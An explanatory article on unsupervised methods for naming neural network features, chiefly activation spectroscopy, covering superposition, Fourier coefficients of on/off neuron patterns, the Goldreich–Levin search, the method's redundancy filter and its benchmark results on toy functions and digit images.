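# Activation spectroscopy, dataset featurization and other unsupervised ways to name a neural network's features

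## Distributed representations and the problem of naming features

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. It consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by a set of weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer produces the right output often enough, such as the correct digit for a picture of handwriting or a likely next word for a text. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation.

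Anyone with access to a neural network can read its activations, but it is harder to tell what they represent, because designers specify how a network learns and not what it learns. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and their unsupervised methods don't require labelled examples of the features they are looking for. Activation spectroscopy (ActSpec) searches for groups of neurons whose joint state drives an output. Sparse autoencoders describe an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Dataset featurization starts from a collection of texts and selects sentences that describe them. Researchers would have little need for these methods if they could inspect neurons one at a time and write down what each one means.

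### Why single neurons resist names

The course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) use the term "local representation" hypothesis for the idea that each neuron corresponds to one interpretable variable. Some neurons fit this hypothesis, but many have no clear mapping to any concept a person could state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron for "blue" that would fit it. The neuron would take a large positive value whenever the word is "blue" and stay near zero otherwise, and raising or lowering its value would shift the network's output towards or away from blue things.

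Researchers usually study what a neuron responds to by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Often the inputs fall into several unrelated groups. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, cite neurons that respond both to cats and to the fronts of cars. They concede that the two might share some subtle visual detail, but think it more likely that several features use the same neuron, which is then called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues apply the term only if intervening on the neuron also affects the network's behaviour for both concepts, which rules out neurons that are merely active for them.

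Polysemantic neurons are evidence of a distributed representation, an encoding in which the joint state of several neurons carries a feature. Reing and colleagues point out that computers encode letters this way. The 8-bit ASCII code stores "A" as 01000001, "a" as 01100001 and the digit "1" as 00110001. No single bit represents "A", and the last bit is on in all three characters. The third bit from the left separates "a" from "A", so an observer who had seen only letters might name it "lower case", but that name would be wrong because the bit is also on in "1".

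A later layer can pick out a single feature from such a code. Black, Sharkey and colleagues, in a post from the research company Conjecture, imagine a neuron A that represents cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that represents dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A neuron in the next layer could add the two values and fire only if the sum exceeds 1.5. A clock face sets A to 1 and leaves B at 0, so the later neuron doesn't fire. A car wheel sets both to 1, so the sum is 2 and it fires. The later neuron therefore detects car wheels reliably, although neither A nor B does so alone.

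### Composition and superposition

The word "distributed" covers two arrangements, one much harder to interpret than the other. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, separates them using an example of coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects, and a purely local code uses one neuron for each.

Composition needs only eight neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes. A green square switches on the "green" and "square" neurons. Its representation is spread over two neurons, but each neuron still has a name, and eight names are enough to understand all sixteen objects.

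In its extreme form, superposition needs only four on/off neurons to represent 16 objects, because four such neurons have 2⁴ = 16 joint states. Each object can have its own pattern, such as 0110 for a green square and 1001 for a green circle. These two patterns share no active neuron, though both objects are green. No part of the code represents "green" by itself, and for most colours and shapes, no weighted sum of the four neurons will pick them out.

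Olah adds that the two arrangements compete for the same capacity. A layer of *m* on/off neurons has 2^*m* joint states. If *n* features can occur in any combination, the layer needs a distinct state for each of the 2^*n* combinations, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If the features never occur together, the same *m* neurons can represent up to 2^*m* of them, but reading them back requires a nonlinear step. Real features probably lie between these extremes. Most are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, and a network can use the states left free by rare combinations to represent something else. In such a mixed code, neurons A and B together might represent "green" and D and E together "square", while each of the four neurons also helps represent other colours or shapes.

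In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such codes. They trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

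Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so one feature at full strength looks like each of its neighbours at roughly a third of full strength. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm as long as neighbouring features rarely occur together, and a threshold can filter out small amounts of it. Higher-dimensional spaces can hold more features with little interference, because although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

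The superposition hypothesis holds that layers in ordinary networks also represent more features than they have neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions. Polysemantic neurons would then be unavoidable. The toy networks show that this can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) still consider it an open question whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

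### The size of the search

If any group of neurons may carry a feature, a complete search must check every group. A layer of *n* neurons has 2^*n* subsets, so a layer of 100 neurons, small by current standards, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion subsets per second would take about 40 trillion years. Limiting the search to groups of at most three neurons reduces the count to 166,750, which is easy to check, but a feature may be spread across more than three neurons.

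The problem is even harder than 2^*n* suggests, because neurons take continuous values and different regions of the space that one group spans could encode different features. Reing and colleagues call the general case "woefully intractable". Their method is feasible because it treats each neuron as either on or off and searches only for the groups that matter to one chosen output.

Other methods look for something other than groups, which is one reason the literature uses the word "feature" for several different things.

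### What counts as a feature

In activation spectroscopy, a feature is a set of neurons, such as neurons 3, 17 and 40 of a given layer, whose on/off states jointly influence the output, but the set has no description of what it represents.

In work on sparse autoencoders, a feature is a direction in activation space. The activation of a layer with *n* neurons is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a direction is a list of *n* weights giving the proportions in which the neurons change together. Elhage and colleagues write the activation as a sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *W*₁ is the direction of the first feature and *x*₁ is its strength. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with only one nonzero weight. Black and colleagues object that this picture fits a linear system better than a real network. Doubling an activation leaves its direction unchanged but can push neurons in later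 layers over their thresholds, so the same direction may have different effects at different strengths.

In dataset featurization, a feature is a sentence that is true or false of a text. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "text x implies a misunderstanding" and defines a feature as a function that assigns each text a 1 or a 0, with a language model as the judge.

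*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds single neurons and the components of circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a particular behaviour, to the list, and attributes the loose usage to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. No one has found a definition that covers all the cases. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which excludes any chemical structure a protein-folding program might have discovered before chemists did. They preferred the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, but admitted that it is slightly circular.

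*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) clears up at least part of the confusion with a distinction from philosophy between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal part that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Activation spectroscopy and sparse autoencoders find vehicles, and someone still has to work out their content. Dataset featurization supplies only content because it works on texts rather than activations, so a sentence that describes a dataset well is not yet a claim about the inside of any network.

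### Finding, naming and use

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. For each method compared here, it helps to ask separately whether it has found a feature, whether it has named the feature correctly, and whether the network uses the feature.

Finding a feature means isolating a candidate, such as a set of neurons or a direction, that varies systematically with the input or output. Naming it means stating which property of the input it encodes. A feature is easy to misname. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the example texts came from. They also note that even arbitrary directions often yield plausible explanations. Barez and colleagues allow that some concepts may form a coherent unit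 inside a network but have no natural description in human terms.

Whether the network uses the feature is a causal question, which researchers usually settle with an intervention. They change the activation while the network runs and check whether the output changes as predicted. A feature that meets one criterion may not meet the others. Researchers may be able to show that a set of neurons drives an output without knowing what the neurons encode. A direction may also closely match a familiar concept but have no effect on the network's later computation.

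A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild the activations of a larger one from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction, and the dictionary can hold more directions than the layer has neurons, so an SAE can in principle recover features in superposition. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition into directions. How these directions relate to human concepts is a separate question. It is also uncertain whether the larger network uses them, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may be non-causal or illusory.

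A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on activations with labelled examples of one chosen property. Because the researcher names the property first, a probe can find only what they already had in mind. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. For example, the local code for Olah's coloured shapes has one neuron for each of the sixteen objects. A probe that adds up the four neurons for red objects will predict "red" without error, even though the code has no feature for "red", only features for a red circle, a red square and so on.

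Activation spectroscopy, dataset featurization and both kinds of autoencoder are unsupervised, so nobody has to specify or label the features in advance. Several of these methods still depend on a language model. In Bravansky and colleagues' procedure, which they say requires no human supervision, OpenAI's model GPT-4o proposes the candidate sentences and decides which texts they are true of, so a property that GPT-4o never proposes cannot enter the list. For sparse autoencoders, researchers often have a language model name each entry afterwards, based on the texts on which it is most active. In a natural language autoencoder, a language model produces the description itself.

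These methods also still depend on human choices. Williams and colleagues observe that a sparse autoencoder produces more or fewer features, at a finer or coarser grain, depending on its settings, and that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. They doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Activation spectroscopy uses no language model and so produces no names, but the researcher still has to choose a layer and the output whose causes the search is meant to find.

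## How activation spectroscopy finds groups of neurons that act together

To use activation spectroscopy, a researcher picks a layer and one output of the network, such as a digit classifier's score for "7". The method treats everything between the layer and that output as a single function *f* of the layer's neurons. Reing and colleagues simplify the inputs by recording only whether each neuron is on (+1) or off (−1). For a ReLU neuron, the natural rule is +1 for a positive value and −1 for zero. The function *f* assigns a number to each of the 2^*n* possible patterns of *n* neurons. This makes it a pseudo-Boolean function, which has binary inputs but can output any number.

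The well-developed theory of functions with on/off inputs includes a fast search for the groups of inputs that matter most. The search assumes that one can evaluate *f* on any pattern, but a trained network produces only a tiny share of the possible patterns. Most of what is new in ActSpec, and most of what is doubtful, comes from trying to make the search work despite this limit.

### The Fourier expansion of an output

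For a group *S* of neurons, let *x*^*S* be the product of their states. The product is +1 if an even number of the neurons are off and −1 if an odd number are off. For a pair, it is +1 when the two neurons are in the same state and −1 when they differ. The empty group has the product 1 by convention.

Every function of on/off patterns is a weighted sum of these products, and only one choice of weights works:

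*f*(*x*) = Σ *f̂*(*S*) · *x*^*S*, where the sum runs over all 2^*n* groups *S*.

The weight *f̂*(*S*) is the Fourier coefficient of the group. To compute it, one multiplies the output by the group's product on every pattern and takes the average:

*f̂*(*S*) = (1/2^*n*) · Σ *f*(*x*) · *x*^*S*, where the sum runs over all 2^*n* patterns *x*.

If the output is also +1 or −1, the coefficient equals the share of patterns on which the output and the product agree, minus the share on which they disagree. A coefficient of 1 means they always agree, −1 means they never agree, and 0 means they agree on half the patterns.

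Black and colleagues' car-wheel neuron, which fires only when neurons A and B are both on, is a simple example. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021), the textbook from which ActSpec takes its mathematics, expands the same function as −1/2 + 1/2 *x*_A + 1/2 *x*_B + 1/2 *x*_A*x*_B. With both neurons on, the terms add up to 1, and for the other three patterns they add up to −1. The "and" of two neurons therefore produces coefficients of equal size on four groups (the pair, each neuron alone and the empty group) rather than one large coefficient on the pair. The "and" of ten neurons involves all 1,024 groups and gives every non-empty one a coefficient of only 1/512, which a search for large coefficients would miss.

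One of O'Donnell's exercises is to prove that if switching a neuron on can only raise the output, or can only lower it, no group containing that neuron has a larger coefficient, in absolute value, than the neuron alone. So when a group's coefficient is larger in absolute value than that of one of its members, switching that member on must raise the output in some patterns of the other neurons and lower it in others. These are the cases in which studying neurons one at a time is most misleading and ActSpec is most useful.

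By Parseval's theorem, the squares of all the coefficients add up to the average of *f*(*x*)². If the output is always +1 or −1, this total is 1. A coefficient of 1/4 or more contributes at least 1/16 of it, so at most 16 groups can have coefficients that large.

When a network's output is +1 or −1, a neuron's influence is the share of on/off patterns in which flipping that neuron changes the output. O'Donnell proves that this equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all groups that contain the neuron. A real network usually outputs a score instead. The same sum then equals the average, over all patterns, of the square of half the difference between the output with the neuron on and the output with it off.

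### A function of four neurons

Reing and colleagues test their method on a function of four neurons, each on or off. The output is +1 if neurons 3 and 4 are both on, or if the states never increase or never decrease from neuron 1 to neuron 4. Otherwise it is −1. Nine of the 16 patterns give +1. O'Donnell's book contains the same function with on and off exchanged, which changes the signs of some coefficients in the expansion but not their absolute values.

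| Coefficient (absolute value) | Groups | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 | {3,4} | 25/64 |
| 3/8 | {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3} | 9/64 each |
| 1/8 | the empty group, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {1,3}, {2,4}, the four groups of three, {1,2,3,4} | 1/64 each |

The squares add up to (25 + 27 + 12)/64 = 1, as the sum rule requires.

The largest coefficient is easy to check by counting. Neurons 3 and 4 are in the same state in eight patterns, and the output is +1 in seven of them. They differ in the other eight, and the output is −1 in six of those. The output therefore agrees with the product *x*₃*x*₄ in 13 patterns and disagrees in three, which gives (13 − 3)/16 = 5/8. Neuron 3 alone has a coefficient of only 1/8, so it agrees with the output in nine of the 16 patterns, one more than expected by chance. Neurons 1 and 4 also have coefficients of 1/8, while neuron 2 has a coefficient of −1/8 and agrees with the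 output in seven patterns. Examining the neurons one at a time would therefore miss the much stronger relationship between the output and *x*₃*x*₄.

The coefficient of {1,4} is −3/8. Because it is negative, the output tends to be +1 when neurons 1 and 4 are in different states.

To get the influence of neuron 3, we add the squares for the eight groups that contain it: 25/64 for {3,4}, 9/64 for {2,3} and 1/64 for each of the other six. The sum is 40/64, or 5/8. Counting gives the same answer, because the output changes in five of the eight pairs of patterns that differ only in neuron 3. Neuron 4 also has an influence of 5/8, and neurons 1 and 2 have 3/8 each. These four numbers rank the neurons correctly, but they no longer show that neurons 3 and 4 work as a pair.

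### The Goldreich–Levin search

With four neurons, it is easy to compute all 16 coefficients. With 100 neurons, there are 2^100 coefficients, each an average over 2^100 patterns, which is far too many to compute. ActSpec therefore builds on an algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin devised in 1989 for a problem in cryptography. According to *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016), Goldreich and Levin's original paper doesn't describe the algorithm clearly, and the usual description in terms of Fourier coefficients comes from Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour.

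O'Donnell describes the search as sorting groups into buckets. At the start, one bucket holds all 2^*n* groups. The algorithm splits it into the groups that contain neuron 1 and those that don't, then splits each new bucket on neuron 2, and so on. A bucket's weight is the sum of the squared coefficients of its groups. If a bucket weighs less than the square of the smallest coefficient of interest, none of its groups can have a coefficient that large, so the algorithm discards the bucket without checking its groups individually. After *n* rounds, each remaining bucket holds a single group.

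Suppose we want every group in the four-neuron function with a coefficient of at least 1/2, so the algorithm keeps only buckets that weigh at least 16/64. It first splits the groups on neuron 1. The groups with neuron 1 weigh 24/64 and those without it weigh 40/64, so it keeps both buckets. Splitting these on neuron 2 gives four buckets. The algorithm keeps the one whose groups contain neither neuron, which weighs 28/64, and drops the other three, which weigh 12/64 each. It splits the remaining bucket on neuron 3, keeps the half that contains neuron 3 (26/64) and drops the other (2/64). The last split, on neuron 4, separates {3}, with 1/64, from {3,4}, with 25/64. The search weighs ten buckets to find {3,4}, which is not many fewer than the 16 coefficients, but the difference grows very quickly with the number of neurons.

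In practice the algorithm can only estimate the weights, so it needs a margin for error. O'Donnell's version takes a threshold τ and discards a bucket when its estimated weight is τ²/2 or less. With high probability, it returns every group whose coefficient has absolute value at least τ and no group whose coefficient has absolute value below τ/2. Because the total weight is 1, at most 4/τ² buckets remain at any time. For 100 neurons and τ = 1/4, that means at most 64 buckets at a time and at most 12,800 weight estimates in total.

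The remaining difficulty is to weigh a bucket that may hold 10²⁹ groups. At any stage, the algorithm has decided some neurons, meaning that it has already split on them, and *S* is the set of decided neurons that every group in the bucket contains. The standard estimator works as follows:

1. Choose a random state for every undecided neuron.
2. Choose two independent random patterns for the decided neurons.
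3. Combine each of these two patterns with the states from step 1, and evaluate *f* on both of the resulting full patterns.
4. Multiply the two outputs together, and multiply the result by *x*^*S* for the first pattern and by *x*^*S* for the second.
5. Repeat many times and take the average.

This works because, when the undecided neurons are held fixed, the average of *f*(*x*) · *x*^*S* over the decided neurons is a sum of the coefficients in the bucket, each multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on the states of the undecided neurons. Two independent patterns of the decided neurons give an estimate of the square of that sum. When the undecided neurons vary at random, the products of two different coefficients cancel out, leaving the sum of the squared coefficients. An error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ requires on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² repetitions, regardless of how many groups the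 bucket holds.

The estimator needs query access, so someone must be able to choose the patterns and obtain the output for each. This is because the two patterns in step 3 must agree on every undecided neuron. Early in the search, nearly all neurons are undecided, and after the first split the two patterns can differ only in neuron 1. Finding a hidden group is much harder without the freedom to choose patterns. *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* notes that recovering one from arbitrary, noisy samples is a well-known problem called learning parity with noise, which researchers consider computationally hard.

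*Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applied the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to a neural network before ActSpec did, although *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) credits ActSpec with the first direct application. The 2023 paper used the algorithm on three blocks of TurboAE, a neural network that learns to protect messages against transmission errors. It sought the single group with the largest coefficient, so it lowered the threshold by binary search to the largest value that gave a stable result. TurboAE takes messages made of bits as input, and every bit pattern is a valid message, so the algorithm can query any pattern, which it can't do in the hidden layers of an image or text classifier.

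### Setting unobserved patterns to zero

A network will produce an output for any on/off pattern forced onto a hidden layer. Reing and colleagues consider such outputs practically useless as evidence of how the network normally operates, because no real input would produce most of the patterns. They therefore replace *f* with a function *g*, called a pseudo-Boolean projection, that equals *f* on the observed patterns and is zero everywhere else.

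Infinitely many functions agree with *f* on the observed patterns, so why choose this one? Their reason is that a value of zero makes an unobserved pattern drop out of every coefficient. If *D* is the set of observed patterns, the coefficient becomes

*ĝ*(*S*) = (1/2^*n*) · Σ *f*(*x*) · *x*^*S*, where the sum runs only over the patterns in *D*.

This is the average over the observed patterns multiplied by |*D*|/2^*n*, the fraction of all possible patterns that were observed.

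The choice has side effects, which a small example from the paper brings out. A layer has five neurons, and only four of its 32 patterns ever occur:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₄ | *x*₅ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | on | on | +1 |
| on | off | off | off | on | −1 |
| off | on | off | off | on | −1 |
| off | off | on | on | on | +1 |

Neurons 3 and 4 each predict the output perfectly, as does the product of neurons 1 and 2. Neuron 5 is always 1 and predicts nothing. Eight groups match the output in all four rows: {3}, {4}, {1,2}, {1,2,3,4} and the same four with neuron 5 added. Each has a coefficient of 4/32 = 1/8, and the other 24 groups have zero. Ideally, only {3}, {4} and {1,2} would have large coefficients. The other five groups match because, in these four rows, adding neuron 5 to a group doesn't change its product. Adding neurons 3 and 4 together doesn't either,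 since they are always equal and their product is always 1. Going by the coefficients alone, a researcher could equally well report that the output depends on the joint state of all five neurons.

Influence is no more informative. Each of the five neurons belongs to four of the eight groups, so all of them have an influence of 4/64 = 1/16, including neuron 5, which never changes. This happens because no two of the four observed patterns differ in just one neuron, so flipping any neuron in an observed pattern produces an unobserved one. *g* is defined as zero for unobserved patterns, and the formula counts the change from ±1 to 0 as an effect of the neuron.

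### Rejecting redundant neurons

ActSpec deals with these ties during the search. In the original algorithm, a neuron joins a group whenever the resulting bucket is heavy enough. ActSpec also requires that the new neuron not be predictable from the neurons already in the group. For every subset of those neurons, including the empty one, it multiplies the new neuron's state by the product of the subset's states and averages the result over the observed patterns. If any average is near +1 or −1, that subset already carries the same information, so ActSpec rejects the neuron.

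A group of *k* neurons has 2^*k* subsets. Reing and colleagues avoid testing each one separately by reusing the idea behind the bucket weights in reverse. They estimate the sum of the squared averages over all subsets and require it to stay below a second threshold, γ. They report that this multiplies the running time only by a constant.

In the five-neuron example, suppose the group already contains neurons 1 and 2. The algorithm rejects neurons 3 and 4 because each equals *x*₁*x*₂ in every row, and it rejects neuron 5 because it equals the product of the empty group, which is always 1. That leaves {1,2}. A branch of the search that skips neurons 1 and 2 ends with {3}, and one that also skips neuron 3 ends with {4}. Of the eight tied groups, the filter keeps exactly the three that one would have hoped for, and neuron 5 no longer has any influence. (The paper explains the redundancy by saying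 that *x*₃ equals *x*₁*x*₂*x*₄*x*₅ on the observed patterns. This is a slip, since that product is 1 in every row. The product of all five neurons is the one that equals *x*₃.)

The filter compares a new neuron only with the members of its own group, so it removes redundancy within a group but not between groups. The search still returns {1,2}, although neuron 3 alone carries the same information. Reing and colleagues suggest recording such relationships instead of discarding them, because it is useful to know when several sets of neurons carry the same information.

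The rule is also strict. A group passes with no redundancy only if the product of every non-empty subset of its neurons averages zero over the observed patterns. This requires all the group's joint states to occur equally often, as if its neurons were independent tosses of a fair coin. A group of *k* neurons has 2^*k* joint states, so a million observed patterns allow at most 19 neurons in a group.

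More seriously, neurons that are usually off can fail the test on their own. A neuron that is on in a tenth of the observed patterns has an average state of −0.8, so its squared overlap with the empty group is 0.64. Unless γ is loose, the filter will treat it much like the constant neuron 5. If most features are absent from most inputs, as work on superposition assumes, many of the neurons that carry them may usually be off too. A looser γ lets these neurons in, but it also lets in more of the redundancy the filter is meant to remove.

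### The sampling guarantee

Reing and colleagues claim that the guarantees of the Goldreich–Levin algorithm still hold after they set the unobserved patterns to zero. Those guarantees rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of random draws is likely to differ from the true average. They argue that because unobserved patterns contribute nothing, drawing uniformly from the observed patterns is equivalent to drawing uniformly from all patterns, up to a constant factor.

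The argument holds for a single coefficient, because *ĝ*(*S*) can be estimated without queries by averaging *f*(*x*) · *x*^*S* over a random sample of observed patterns. If the output is +1 or −1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 14,000 randomly drawn patterns are enough to estimate this average to within 0.05 for all groups of up to three among 100 neurons at once, with 99 per cent confidence.

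The estimator for a bucket's weight, however, multiplies the outputs of *g* for two patterns that agree on every undecided neuron. Since *g* is zero for unobserved patterns, only matching pairs of observed patterns contribute, and a finite sample of real activations may contain few of them. Each pattern also matches itself, but these pairs add the same amount to every bucket at a given stage, so they can't help to choose between buckets.

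In the five-neuron example, a useful pair after the split on neuron 1 would have to differ only in neuron 1. No such pair exists, and the two buckets have equal weights. These are the true weights of *g*, so more sampling would not change them. After the split on neuron 2, the first and last rows form a useful pair because they agree on neurons 3, 4 and 5. The two middle rows form another for the same reason. The weights now differ, and the search can drop the groups that contain only one of neurons 1 and 2.

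In a larger layer, the useful pairs may appear too late in the search to help. In the best case, a group's product matches an output of +1 or −1 on every observed pattern. Even then, with 100 neurons and a million observed patterns, the group's squared coefficient is only |*D*|/2^*n* of the total weight, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. Finding it requires a threshold so low that O'Donnell's limit on the number of live buckets rises from 64 to about 5 × 10²⁴. If the observed patterns were scattered at random, the bucket containing the group would start to stand out only after about 80 of the 100 splits. The claim that the guarantee survives up to a constant factor is true in a sense, but the constant is 2^*n*/|*D*|, which cancels the saving that made the search attractive.

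Query access doesn't make the search easier either, because a query about an unobserved pattern returns zero, which the researcher already knew. *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (2019) makes this point about the closely related problem of finding large coefficients of a probability distribution. When the patterns with non-zero probability are known explicitly, queries and random samples are equivalent. Finding all large coefficients for groups of up to *k* inputs is then at least as hard as learning a parity of about *k* inputs with noise. Many researchers believe that this takes time that grows as *n* to a power proportional to *k*. If so, no algorithm can do fundamentally better than trying all the small groups.

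ActSpec may still work on real networks. Similar inputs produce similar patterns, so real activations contain more near-duplicates than random ones would, though how many more has to be measured for each layer. The redundancy filter also cuts branches that the weights can't. It works well with limited data because its estimate needs pairs of patterns that agree on the few neurons already chosen, and such pairs are common. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, the method came close to the true influences of 100 variables, but 96 of these were random bits, so patterns outside the sample were as valid as those in it. The mathematics fully supports only a more limited method, which estimates the coefficients of all small groups directly from the observed patterns but can't find large groups.

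### What on/off states leave out

Reducing each neuron to +1 or −1 discards how strongly it is active. A ReLU neuron counts as on whether its activation is 0.01 or 5, although its effect on later layers may differ. Activation functions smoother than the ReLU have no exact off state, so the researcher must choose a cut-off, and the resulting patterns depend on that choice.

Reing and colleagues acknowledge that reducing activations to on/off patterns could lose a lot of information when a layer uses a dense continuous code. They report that each pattern corresponded to a unique activation vector in every experiment they ran, but they are unsure how far this applies to other networks.

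Each observed pattern came from only one activation, so *f* is well defined on the observed data. If two different activations shared a pattern, the network might give them different outputs, and *f* would have no definite value there. But finding one activation per pattern is weak evidence that the strengths don't matter. A layer of 100 neurons has so many possible patterns that two inputs may rarely share one, regardless of how the later layers use the strengths. The patterns would then identify the inputs without showing which properties of the activation drive the output.

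Information loss is easiest to see in narrow layers. Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored five features in two dimensions, as the corners of a pentagon. Two neurons have only four on/off patterns, so at least two of the five features must share a pattern. The network's features differ in direction, and the signs of two coordinates can't distinguish all five directions.

Uniqueness also makes the search harder. The more varied the patterns are, the fewer pairs of activations agree on all the undecided neurons. The same variety that makes binarizing appear harmless in a layer may therefore leave the bucket weights with little information.

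## What activation spectroscopy has been shown to recover

Reing and colleagues tested ActSpec on a classifier of handwritten digits, on a language model that labels the emotion in a sentence, and on small functions whose true answers they knew, which are the only one of the three that allows an exact check.

### Functions with a known answer

The first test used the function of four neurons from the previous section, in which {3,4} has the largest coefficient. Reing and colleagues implemented the function in two networks. One network has six layers and hand-set weights that compute all 16 products and sum them. They trained the other, which has three layers, to a mean squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

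Most interpretability methods score inputs one at a time and don't return groups. To allow a comparison, Reing and colleagues used ActSpec's coefficients to calculate each neuron's influence. They compared the results with those of eight attribution methods, which score each input by its contribution to the output on a given example, and averaged those scores over all examples. The true shares of total influence are 0.1875 each for neurons 1 and 2 and 0.3125 each for neurons 3 and 4. The table reports error as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares. It is 0 if every share is right and 1 if all the importance went to the wrong neurons.

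| Method | Hand-set weights | Trained | Constant neuron added | 96 noise neurons, 1,000 samples | 96 noise neurons, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 0.467 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.156 | 0.086 | 0.335 | 0.376 | 0.314 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.156 | 0.105 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.338 |
| Saliency | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.166 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.185 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.696 | 0.693 |
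| Feature Ablation | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.485 |
| Shapley Values | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.475 | too slow | too slow |
| Shapley Sampling | 0.156 | 0.031 | 0.469 | too slow | too slow |
| ActSpec | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.188 |

Rating all four neurons equally important would give a distance of 0.125. Saliency is the only attribution method that does better than this on the network with hand-set weights, but all eight do on the trained network. Both networks compute the same function, so the attributions depend on how a network computes it. ActSpec gives the same result for both because it uses only the output for each pattern.

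The zeros in the first two columns depend on an assumption about coefficients that ActSpec did not return. It returned only the four largest, and influences calculated from these alone give shares of about 0.173 and 0.327 and a distance of about 0.03. That distance would still be the lowest in both columns, though only just below Shapley Sampling's on the trained network. To get exactly 0, one has to spread the remaining weight of 12/64 evenly over the other 12 groups. This is correct for this function, but a researcher who didn't already know the function would have no reason to assume it. The choice of target also favours ActSpec, since influence follows from the Fourier coefficients by a formula, whereas the attribution methods were designed to measure other quantities.

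The third column shows results for a network that Reing and colleagues trained with a fifth input neuron, which is always on and so carries no information about the output. Every attribution method still gave this neuron some importance, and often the most. Treating all five neurons as equally important would give a distance of 0.225, and seven of the eight methods did worse.

ActSpec scores 0 because its redundancy filter rejects any neuron that never changes. Without the filter, the Fourier coefficients would give the constant neuron a fifth of the total influence, because half of the 32 possible patterns never occur and the function is set to zero on them. The distance would then be 0.2, which is worse than Saliency's.

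Reing and colleagues conclude that attribution methods have a fundamental bias towards "active" variables. Whether this bias is an error depends on what one wants to measure. A network can use a constant input as part of its thresholds. Switching that input off would change the output, and a method that removes inputs would correctly detect this effect. ActSpec instead identifies which neurons account for the differences between the observed outputs.

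The last test adds 96 neurons of random noise to the original four. With 1,000 samples per estimate, ActSpec gets within a distance of 0.0424 of the true influences. With 50 samples, it reliably finds only the largest coefficients, such as that of {3,4}, and the distance rises to 0.1875, as large as the error from missing neuron 1 or neuron 2 completely. It still does better than Saliency, the next best method. However, independent noise is easy for the redundancy filter because no noise neuron predicts another, whereas neurons in a trained layer are often correlated.

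### Digit images and dropout

Reing and colleagues next experimented on a three-layer classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They first ran ActSpec on the input layer, where each "neuron" is a black or white pixel, so a person can look at the groups ActSpec returns.

When the data contained only 0s and 8s, ActSpec ranked the pixels in the bar across the middle of the 8 as most important. For 7s and 1s, it picked out the top bar of the 7 and pixels that reflect its width and angle. With all ten digits, it picked out pixels around the general outline of each digit. Reing and colleagues find this plausible, since a top bar no longer identifies a 7 when other digits have one too. Integrated Gradients and Saliency highlighted roughly the same pixels whether the data contained two digits or ten.

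Reing and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the two attribution methods, but it may not be one. Both methods describe a single pretrained network, whose weights don't change when a researcher shows it only 1s and 7s, so an explanation of how it recognises a 7 could reasonably stay the same. ActSpec's coefficients are averages over the observed images, so they change with the choice of images even if the network doesn't. The pixel sets therefore describe the data as well as the network. The comparison is also only visual and doesn't test whether changing the selected pixels affects the classification more than changing others.

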